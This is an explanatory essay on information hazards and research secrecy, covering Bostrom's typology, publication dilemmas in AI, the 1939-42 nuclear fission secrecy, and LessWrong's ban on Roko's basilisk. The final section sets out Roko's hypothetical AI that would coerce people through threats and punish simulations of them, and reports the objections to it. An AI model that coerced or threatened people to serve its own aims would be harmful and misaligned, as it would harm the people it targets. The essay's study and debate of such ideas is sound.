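# Information hazard policies and secrecy norms in AI research

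## What an information hazard is

An information hazard, or "infohazard", is a risk that true information will harm the person who learns it or others. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Biologists who work on pathogens and people who find software flaws face such hazards, and AI researchers have faced them since about 2010. Some AI researchers have responded by banning a subject from a forum, keeping results inside an organisation, cutting passages from papers, or giving only selected users access to a new model.

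### The definition and four of its types

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He used nearly the same wording in a 2009 draft of *Information Hazards*, so the concept is slightly older than the first of the AI cases.

The definition excludes falsehoods. They hurt people too, but many of the ways they do so are obvious, and Bostrom wanted to catalogue the less obvious harms of truth. A true statement about a falsehood can still be an information hazard. In one of Bostrom's examples, Bob believes everything in a scripture and intends to obey it, but he has not yet read its command to drink sea water. Anyone who tells him about the passage gives him true information about the book, and he becomes ill by obeying it. Telling someone about a mistaken argument can do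 harm in the same way, because it is true that somebody has made the argument, and the person who hears it may act on it or worry about it.

The definition also covers risks that never lead to harm. According to a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology is an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The post suggests the term "potential information hazard" for material that nobody has a specific reason to fear, because calling all such material an information hazard would extend the label to the whole of biology.

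Bostrom's catalogue lists about thirty kinds of information hazard, according to *Information hazards: a very simple typology* (Bradshaw, 2020). Describing the AI cases requires four of them.

A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific information. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An everyday example is the code to a neighbour's front door.

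An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because a capable person can work them out. A thief who didn't know that people keep spare keys under flowerpots would benefit a good deal from learning it. Bostrom adds that a demonstration alone can be enough: once a nuclear bomb had been demonstrated, anyone who set out to build one knew that it was possible.

An attention hazard can arise even when everyone could already find the information. Most thieves know that people hide keys under flowerpots, but a newsletter that scolds the residents of one street for doing so still saves a thief the work of finding a street to target. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to choose from, and a public warning narrows the choice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. When Western powers publicly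 renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began to develop its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, emphasises instead that al-Qaeda took its laboratory methods from articles in scientific journals, though the large-scale attack it planned never happened. The two accounts are compatible, because public attention can prompt a group to seek a weapon that published research then helps it make.

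A psychological reaction hazard is a risk to the well-being of the person who receives the information, through sadness, disappointment or some other effect on the mind. For example, when Bostrom's father missed an important football match because of work, he would avoid all news until he could watch the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist dropping hints.

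### Hazard to the knower and hazard to others

Bostrom's term covers both a football score and a weapon blueprint, and that breadth has caused trouble on internet forums about AI risk. Some writers there use "infohazard" only for knowledge that hurts whoever has it. Liu and Writer mention an extreme fictional case in *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, an educational video script: the Monty Python sketch about a joke that makes people die laughing. Another is the "basilisk" in a 1988 short story by David Langford, an image that kills anyone who sees it.

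Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and founded the forum LessWrong, wanted "infohazard" to have only its narrow meaning, information that harms the person who knows it. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, asked readers to imagine a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society as a whole would still prefer that nobody knew it. He settled on the word "exfohazard" for this kind of information.

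One commenter under the post objected that people in biodefence use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense and should be allowed to keep it. The commenter had earlier proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower, but said the word had not caught on. Professional usage supports the objection, since Lewis and colleagues and the RAND working paper both start from Bostrom's definition. "Hazard to the knower" and "hazard to others" are plainer than any of the coined terms, and they distinguish two kinds of hazard that need different rules.

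Some information harms the person who learns it, such as the ending of a novel they are still reading. Spoiler tags, which hide a passage until the reader clicks on it, and content warnings let people avoid such information if they wish. These rules need little policing because anyone who ignores them bears the harm. The same label on a recipe for a weapon protects nobody, because the person who reads on gains something while strangers are harmed, and the label helps people searching for such a recipe find it. To contain a hazard to others, the holder has to keep the material from people who want it. This requires some form of secrecy, so somebody has to decide who may know.

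A warning has to describe the content well enough for readers to choose whether to read it, without giving it away. A spoiler warning for a novel can do this by giving the title. There may be no neutral way to describe a disturbing idea, however, and readers cannot judge whether the danger is real without looking at it.

Some information fits both categories. Bradshaw describes "mindset hazards", truths that lead people to act badly when combined with their other beliefs or biases, and he concedes that the line between these and information that simply hurts the knower is fuzzy. A frightening idea may torment one reader and lead another to do something reckless, and a moderator who hides it behind a warning addresses only the first problem.

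### Secrets of other kinds

Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes harms that have little to do with danger to the public. A firm worried about losing its trade secrets faces an "intellectual property hazard", and someone with an awkward past faces an "embarrassment hazard". This is too broad for judging whether a restriction is justified, since almost any secret would then qualify as protection against a hazard. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* uses a narrower class, the "information hazard of concern", which is information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health and safety, agriculture, the environment or national security.

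Kinds of secrecy differ in whom they protect from the harm of disclosure. Keeping a trade secret protects the owner's business, keeping a matter private protects the person concerned, and hiding something embarrassing protects the institution that would look bad. Keeping an information hazard secret protects third parties or the reader.

Companies use the same methods to protect trade secrets as they do to contain information hazards. One company wants to keep a training method from its competitors, and another fears what criminals would do with it. Both will have their staff sign non-disclosure agreements and leave the method out of the published paper, so an outsider can't tell which motive is at work. Often a single company has both. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have historically often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote about secrecy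 and national security, to explain that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so it is no surprise that they regard publication as dangerous, perhaps sincerely. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on biology which argues that researchers should limit the potential for misuse, but that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives.

### The range of restrictions

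Between full publication and total secrecy lie several intermediate measures, and they differ in how much an outsider can still find out.

| Restriction | What the holder of the information does | What outsiders can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Topic ban | Forbids a group to discuss a subject | That there is a ban, and usually what it is about |
| Silence | Publishes nothing | Often nothing, not even that something is missing |
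| Delay | Publishes later | Everything, after the wait |
| Redaction | Publishes a document with passages removed | The rest of the document, and sometimes the gap |
| Managed access | Gives the material only to applicants it has vetted | That the material exists and how to apply |
| Staged release | Publishes a system in steps and watches for misuse in between | The early steps |

In computer security, according to Liu and Writer, people who discover a flaw in a program often tell the company before they tell the public, so that the company has time to fix it. The delay has to be short, because a criminal may find the same flaw.

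Redaction has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and the journal agreed to publish the work without the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from would-be poisoners but also, as Lewis and colleagues recount, from most of the laboratories that could have developed a treatment. The precaution also made it harder to check how dangerous the toxin was. When other groups eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both how different the sequence was and whether the antitoxins worked.

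An institution can also choose among the measures by a fixed procedure. The RAND working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, proposes that reviewers score each project for the probability and impact of misuse. The combined score places the project in one of four classes, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction, riskier work may continue while its authors withhold methods or data, and in rare cases the institution stops the project. Bostrom mentions another option, which is to invest less in finding the information. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

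Any of these measures can draw attention to the information it is meant to conceal. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to have a photograph of her house removed from a public database that few people had heard of. According to Liu and Writer, hundreds of thousands of people then downloaded the picture.

Concealment can also fail when only a few experts notice it. In 1945 American scientists published the Smyth report, a general account of how they had built the atomic bomb. Between the first and second public editions, somebody deleted a few sentences about how certain fission products hinder further fission, a problem that had nearly kept the reactors at Hanford from running. Liu and Writer report that Soviet researchers noticed the deletion and concluded that the effect was important. Quietly removing a passage may therefore avoid public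 curiosity but still alert a rival laboratory that compares the editions.

### The norm of sharing

All these measures are exceptions to the scientific norm of sharing findings. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists consider binding on one another. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership, and considered secrecy its antithesis. Because scientists build on each other's work, their findings belong to the community, and the discoverer owns only the recognition. Scientists must publish to be recognized, so they have both a duty and a personal incentive to share their findings.

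Merton's example of a scientist who violated the norm of sharing findings is Henry Cavendish, the English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Other scientists admired his talent but disapproved of his reticence, although he gained nothing by it. Merton knew that scientists often departed from the norm, and he discussed at some length how it conflicted with patents, which give an owner exclusive rights over an invention. In a footnote added after the war, he wrote that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work, but he did not make an exception to the norm for that reason. His essay does not consider scientists who stay silent because publication would endanger people.

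Governments have adopted versions of the same presumption. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1985 US policy that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the German constitution, which guarantees freedom of research. Both still allow research to be withheld, but they put the burden of justifying it on whoever withholds it.

For the AI cases, that burden comes down to four questions. Was the restriction justified, given the likelihood and size of the harm and the value of openness? What did the people who imposed it tell outsiders, and did outsiders know that something had been withheld? Did the restriction prompt anyone to look for the withheld information? Who decided on the restriction, on what grounds, and who could lift it?

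## When withholding knowledge is justified

Withholding a finding is justified if it prevents more harm than it causes. In AI research, this depends on whether publication would help attackers more than defenders, how soon others would publish the same result, how many groups could release it on their own, and how much secrecy would harm science and the public. Nobody can measure these things beforehand. Nuclear physicists had to guess at all of them in 1939, when they learned that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible, and historians can now compare their guesses with what happened.

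### Attackers and defenders

A paper about a dangerous technique reaches both people who would misuse it and people who would guard against misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines which side gains more. They borrowed the offence-defence balance from international relations, where scholars had applied it to weapons such as the machine gun, and extended it to individual pieces of knowledge.

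Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another. They also gain little if they cannot use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment and further expertise. Defensive research can help attackers too, since they can learn from a detector's design what they have to evade.

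Publishing a discovery most helps people of middling ability, who can apply it but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone's limits depend on what researchers release. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had helps almost everyone who can use it. Ready-to-run code extends the zone down to beginners. The weights of a trained model, which are the numbers it has learned, matter most to people who could not have paid for the training.

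Defenders may also already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. The benefit to them also depends on how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put in place. A warning is valuable when the paper identifies one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is a single, obvious way to misuse the technology.

The benefits of disclosing a software flaw usually outweigh the risks, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. The usual practice of telling the maker first and the public later therefore makes sense, whether a person or an AI system found the flaw.

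In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Publishing flaws is normal practice in computer security, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because AI systems can take the place of people in ordinary social life. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The trick works because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that can't be fixed with a software patch. Software might detect the fake, but using it could mean monitoring calls and flagging ordinary conversations by mistake. Attackers can also train their systems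 against a detector. The developers of Grover, a fake news generator, found that the articles left after their detector filtered its output were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of these articles.

The defenders in such cases are often large technology companies whose own researchers would probably have reached the same insight, so publication may teach them little. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

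Other AI researchers have favoured disclosure. Grover's makers released it because they expected malicious groups to build such generators anyway and wanted defenders to have one to study. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, who trained a program to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, argued that suppressing the result could deny people the chance to protect themselves and lawmakers the chance to act (Hagendorff, 2019, *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*). By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria this argument is weak, since people can't change their faces and would have to wait for new laws.

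Anyone who wants to withhold a result also faces the harder task of predicting what defenders would do with it, and those defenders may be people they have never heard of. When the journal left out the botulinum sequence in 2013, it also kept the sequence from laboratories that could have worked on a treatment. Even a correct prediction would not settle whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse, and they acknowledge that the general benefits of sharing a technology may outweigh the harm to security.

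### How soon others would find it

Withholding a result achieves nothing once somebody else has published it. If other groups find and publish it at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance that it is out within t years is 1 − exp(−rt). The figures below are illustrative, since no one has measured r for a dangerous AI result.

| Rate r (per year) | Average wait | Public after one year | Public after three years |
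|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 10% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 39% | 78% |
| 2 | 6 months | 86% | over 99% |

Secrecy therefore gains time, which is useful only if someone uses it to prepare. If r is 0.5 and defenders need a year, the secret has a 61% chance of lasting long enough, but the time is wasted if the defenders don't know they should be preparing.

Researchers often argue that their own paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Hagendorff replies that nobody knows another group will do so, only that one might. He adds that people imitate one another, so a researcher who holds back makes it more likely that others will too. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument from the decision altogether. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do, because if every group reasons that the others will publish, all of them will.

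An agreement between groups to withhold a result can greatly reduce the chance that it becomes public. Suppose that five other groups each find the result at a rate of 0.1 a year. If they all publish, the combined rate r is 0.5. If four of them agree to withhold it, r falls to 0.1, and the chance that the result is public within three years falls from 78% to 26%. But if only one of them agrees, the chance is still 70%. A researcher who withholds a result because the whole field ought to do so gives up the credit for the discovery, and may achieve almost nothing if few others do the same. The argument that someone else will publish is therefore a fairly good reason for a group to publish if it has tried to coordinate and failed, but a poor excuse for a field that could coordinate.

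Some people doubt that secrets last. The forum post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues from the proverb that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone. On this view, keeping a secret within a group protects nobody and only gives the group a head start over the rest of the world. The post's second premise is that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. It concludes that anyone who shares a dangerous secret with at least one other person has a duty to broadcast it, after some process of responsible disclosure with the local government.

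As the proverb says, a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. But the author concedes that a secret can last a long time even if it can't last forever, which defeats most of the argument against secrecy, because its advocates need only delay. The argument also assumes that universal knowledge is safe, which is false for any weapon against which there is no defence. One commenter distinguished hazards that people can mitigate from hazards that reliably cause catastrophe, and argued that a person acting alone is not clever enough to tell which kind they have found. The commenter favoured responsible disclosure over telling either nobody or everybody.

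### When any one group can publish

Often several groups hold the same result, and any of them can release it without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when agents who care only about the common good each decide alone whether to take some step, somebody takes it more often than is best. The agent who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

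Suppose that releasing a result would be a mistake, and that each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release. The chance that at least one group releases it is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

A veto produces the opposite error. If release would do good and any one of the ten groups can block it, the same arithmetic gives a 65% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. A vote does much better than either. If release requires at least six of the ten groups to agree, the chance of a mistaken release is about 1 in 7,000 and the chance of a mistaken block about 1 in 600. These figures depend heavily on the groups erring independently. Groups that read the same papers and share the same assumptions will often be wrong together, and if they always agree, a vote is no better than asking one of them.

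Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", roughly that people who can each act alone should be reluctant to act against the judgement of the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), a journal version, repeats the case. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that this version concedes that the historical record does not support the principle. This is a serious objection, because a majority can be wrong for a long time, and conformity would then keep useful findings hidden.

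*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another post, objects that many people mistake the curse for a flaw in collective action that affects all kinds of agents. A group that knows about the danger can become more cautious. Each of the ten groups would have to reduce its own chance of a mistaken release to about 1% to bring the overall chance back down to 10%. A group can also ask why the others have kept quiet. They may have seen a danger that it missed, or they may never have found the result, and the group can't tell which from their silence alone.

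### What secrecy costs

Withholding research makes its errors harder to correct. Hagendorff notes that outsiders find it harder to replicate a result, and so to confirm or refute it, if they can't see the full paper. This also applies to the claim that the result is dangerous. A group that overestimates the danger of its discovery will keep it secret, and nobody outside will be able to correct the mistake.

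Scientists who withhold their work lose credit, and their careers depend on long publication lists, so Hagendorff asks how institutions could compensate them. He also sees the opposite problem, where an organisation that shows its work only to selected colleagues or journalists may be using secrecy as marketing.

When laboratories withhold research, the public loses some ability to see what they are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness helps outsiders hold AI laboratories to account for the ethics and safety of their projects. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn that secrecy could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over advances in AI, and that laboratories could use the fear of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

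These drawbacks are real but easy to exaggerate, because AI research was never completely open. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers always publish fully runnable systems, and that many papers lack the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication. Researchers leave these out mostly for practical and commercial reasons. A safety restriction should therefore be compared with this ordinary practice, and it may remove less than it seems to. Researchers can also share a sensitive result with selected reviewers, which preserves some error correction, though someone has to choose the reviewers.

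### Two proposed tests

Hagendorff proposes that researchers assess a dangerous finding by five criteria: how great the potential harm is, how soon it could happen, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need, and whether anyone would foresee or notice the misuse. He adds that a research group can choose how much to release, from the bare idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in plain language), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model and the source code to a finished product, and that the risk grows with each addition. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional players at six-player poker, stopped at pseudocode to avoid harming the poker community and online poker companies.

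The criteria measure how dangerous a finding is, not how much good withholding it does. Knowledge that anyone can buy is more dangerous than knowledge only experts can obtain, but withholding one more paper about it achieves less. Hagendorff also gives no weights or thresholds, so two reviewers could agree on all five criteria and still disagree about whether to publish.

Whittlestone and Ovadya try to explain why people disagree about when to withhold AI research. They begin with the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, which calls for restricting access when misuse is dangerous and highly probable but also for AI research to remain open to all. They think people weigh these principles differently mainly because they disagree about the risks of misuse and of secrecy, whether restrictions work, and whether far more dangerous systems will arrive soon. Someone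 who expects such systems soon may want to practise now by restricting results that hardly need it.

They then list five questions that a publication policy has to answer: what forms of release are available, when to use each, what process leads to the decision, who takes part in it, and who manages and pays for all this. A form of release is a combination of what researchers release, when, and to whom. In the policy they quote, Google promises to review the risks of abuse before sharing its research. The quoted passage lists the factors in the review but not the people who carry it out. The five questions are mainly useful for identifying policies that make nobody in particular responsible for the decision. They don't settle whether to publish.

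### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may release more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If each fission causes more than one other, the reaction grows and can become an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such chain reactions since 1933, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history that draws on the physicists' papers and on interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought the reaction he had in mind would not work, and they were right. They also found the idea of secrecy in science alien.

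In January 1939, Szilard heard that German physicists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

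Szilard's case for secrecy was strong on the offence-defence balance. Shevlane and Dafoe use nuclear engineering as an example of knowledge that favours attack, because no adequate defence against the bomb exists and the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. It was less certain that a bomb could be built. Fermi, Niels Bohr and the leading French physicists all considered one unlikely for many years, if ever, and Weart thinks they were right about the kind of bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium.

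On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He suggested they might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would send a cable if anyone agreed on definite steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own research on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission did release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists reached the same result independently. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a biographical page, dates the confirmations in New York and Paris to the same month. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish.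 He asked the journal to delay the papers. Fermi was following what would be named the principle of conformity seventy years later, and it worked among colleagues who could meet in one room.

At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a detailed plan to Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support, and a group in Washington that had published related results agreed to withhold further papers. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

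Joliot refused in early April, for several reasons that his team later recalled. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues did not expect everyone to keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came only from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the funds they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that copies of the manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. And an American press release had wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of something the Washington group had found earlier, so the secret seemed to be out. The Smyth report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), gives only one reason, hedged with "apparently", which is that an American letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.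 Weart's account is more reliable because he had the cables and the team's recollections.

The French overestimated the rate of rediscovery. They believed that scientists everywhere were working on the neutrons from fission, but Weart found only one other group, at Columbia, doing a similar experiment at the time. An agreement between the two groups might therefore have delayed the result considerably. Joliot's doubts about the pact were more reasonable. Szilard had failed to send the promised cable, and the French would have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

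The refusal had consequences within weeks. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's effort disastrous, though the note also alarmed people who would defend against a German bomb and helped to start the British research.

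American physicists imposed secrecy on themselves a year later, one paper at a time. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper concluding that a reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. That spring he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it extremely low, which made carbon suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure, Fermi lost his temper. He agreed only when George Pegram, the senior physicist whom the Columbia group treated as its arbiter, asked him to keep the work secret.

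In late May Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest way to build a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported the first step of the same process. They hadn't seen the connection with fission, so their case differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which someone weighs the risk and misjudges it. A rule that relies on authors to recognise their own dangerous results will miss cases like this one.

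Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up the committee that closed the gap. Weart dates Breit's plan to about the beginning of June 1940, while Smyth dates his proposal to a meeting in April. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a subcommittee of physicists and then told the editors whether to print them. The subcommittee let harmless papers through, but sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

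That promise addressed a complaint that had troubled Szilard's earlier efforts. He had told the government that a young physicist should not have to sacrifice a publication without compensation, and had suggested a special fund to supplement salaries. A dated manuscript was cheaper than a fund, and it preserved the priority that scientists compete for. But it left young authors without a published paper while they looked for work, and in 1945 Smyth still only hoped that the papers would appear, at least in part.

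Smyth calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was purely voluntary. Several conditions made this possible. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. One editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, also handled nearly all important American physics papers. AI research has no such bottleneck. Hagendorff points out that companies do research outside academic publishing and that anyone can post a paper to a preprint server, a website that distributes papers before peer review. When asked what they would do with a method for breaking encryption, mathematicians typically said they would post it immediately.

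The carbon measurement is the best evidence that the secrecy mattered. In experiments later in 1940, German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs a substantial number of neutrons. They gave it up as a moderator and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Fermi's figure could have corrected the mistake. Preventing error correction is normally a drawback of secrecy, but here it was the main benefit. It also affected friends, since the British too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A stronger claim is hard to support, because the Germans might have checked their measurement or failed for other reasons. Still, a competent rival looked for the same number and got it wrong, which shows that rediscovery is less certain than a constant rate suggests.

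The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and the *Physical Review* published the finding. After the German invasion, he served in the air force and followed foreign journals when he could. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that he noticed articles on uranium had disappeared and inferred that foreign governments had classified the subject and were building a bomb. He wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor; Sergei Kaftanov, the government's science official; and Joseph Stalin. A review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb dates the letter to Stalin to April 1942.

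In September 1942 Stalin authorised new research into whether a bomb was feasible. Kaftanov later recalled Flyorov's letters as an essential factor, but the biographical entry cites recollections published in 1985, more than forty years after the events. The reviewer of Holloway's book thinks it is unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence was also gathering what Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* calls remarkable information about research in Britain and, later, the United States. Flyorov's inference from silence was correct and he acted on it, but its effect on Stalin remains uncertain. Soviet spying is better evidence than Flyorov's letters for the view that secrets known to many people get out.

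The Americans did not hide their censorship of science. Time reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. Because the rule covered every science, it did not reveal which one mattered most, but a reader who knew the journals could see which field's papers had stopped appearing. The committee was not the only cause of the missing papers. Smyth notes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, and that the number of papers sent to the committee fell almost to zero. Flyorov would probably have found fewer physics papers in the journals even if Breit had never written to an editor.

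## The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, 2010 to 2015

In July 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky banned an argument from his forum, LessWrong, because he thought it might hurt the people who read it. A member called Roko had suggested that a future AI might torture anyone who had known it could exist and had done too little to bring it about. By this reasoning, reading the argument exposed people to a threat they would have escaped if they had never thought of such an AI. That would make the argument a hazard to the knower, like the deadly image in David Langford's story, and members later called it "Roko's basilisk". The measurements that physicists withheld in 1940 posed a different danger, since they might have helped Germany build a bomb.

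The ban lasted a little over five years. By the time it ended, the argument was famous, and many outsiders thought LessWrong's members believed it.

### The argument

Roko combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas. "Coherent extrapolated volition" was a proposal that a very powerful AI should pursue what humanity wants while leaving room for moral progress. People at the Singularity Institute, LessWrong's parent organisation, were still discussing it in 2010. (The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which chose to keep its research private by default.) "Timeless decision theory" was a proposal for how to choose when another agent's decision is linked to one's own.

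The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the purpose of timeless decision theory. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, a player considers only what a choice will cause. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the player should defect. But if the other player is an exact copy of the first, certain to make the same choice, cooperating yields $10 and defecting yields $1. Timeless decision theory recommends cooperating because it takes into account the link between the two choices, even though neither causes the other.

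Two agents who live at different times could be linked in the same way if each could predict the other well enough. Roko used this possibility to construct a threat:

1. An AI that wanted the best for humanity would want to exist as early as possible, since people die every day whom it could have saved.
2. It could not act on the past, but people in the past could think about how it would behave.
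3. If they expected it to punish everyone who knew about the risk of human extinction and gave less than all their spare income to prevent it, some of them would give more.
4. The AI might therefore adopt a policy of punishing such people and carry it out later, perhaps on detailed simulations of them.
5. The threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so they would be its targets.

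Later retellings often present Roko's post as an appeal for donations. Rob Bensinger explains in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko was in fact arguing against building an AI of this kind. When another member objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the institute to choose a goal that would not let an AI threaten the people trying to reduce the risk of extinction.

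### Why most readers rejected it

Most LessWrong members who commented thought the argument failed. Once the AI exists, nothing it does can make people in the past work harder, so punishing them wastes resources.

Timeless decision theory complicates this objection. An agent that keeps its promises even when breaking them would benefit it can gain cooperation it would otherwise lose, and a threat resembles a promise. Suppose a policy of punishing people who don't help the AI leads a share q of those who know about it to help. If each helper adds g to the AI's utility and punishing each of the others subtracts c, the policy benefits the AI only if qg > (1 − q)c.

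Yudkowsky argued on Reddit in 2014 that the AI gains nothing from a policy of punishment if people would help just as much without it. Someone frightened by an imaginary AI responds to what they imagine, whatever the real one will do. The real AI would get the same help without punishing anyone, so it would do better not to spend resources on punishment. Only a person who could accurately predict whether the AI would carry out its threat could give it a reason to do so, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to do this even on purpose.

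Refusing to give in to threats also removes the motive for making them. If everyone ignores the threat, q is zero and the policy has only drawbacks. Yudkowsky had recommended this response in his first comment on the post, in 2010. He also pointed out that one could just as easily imagine an AI with the opposite demands. This resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God to be safe from hell. The reply is that a different god might punish that belief. In 2020, Roko compared his own argument to the wager and accepted that the same reply defeats it.

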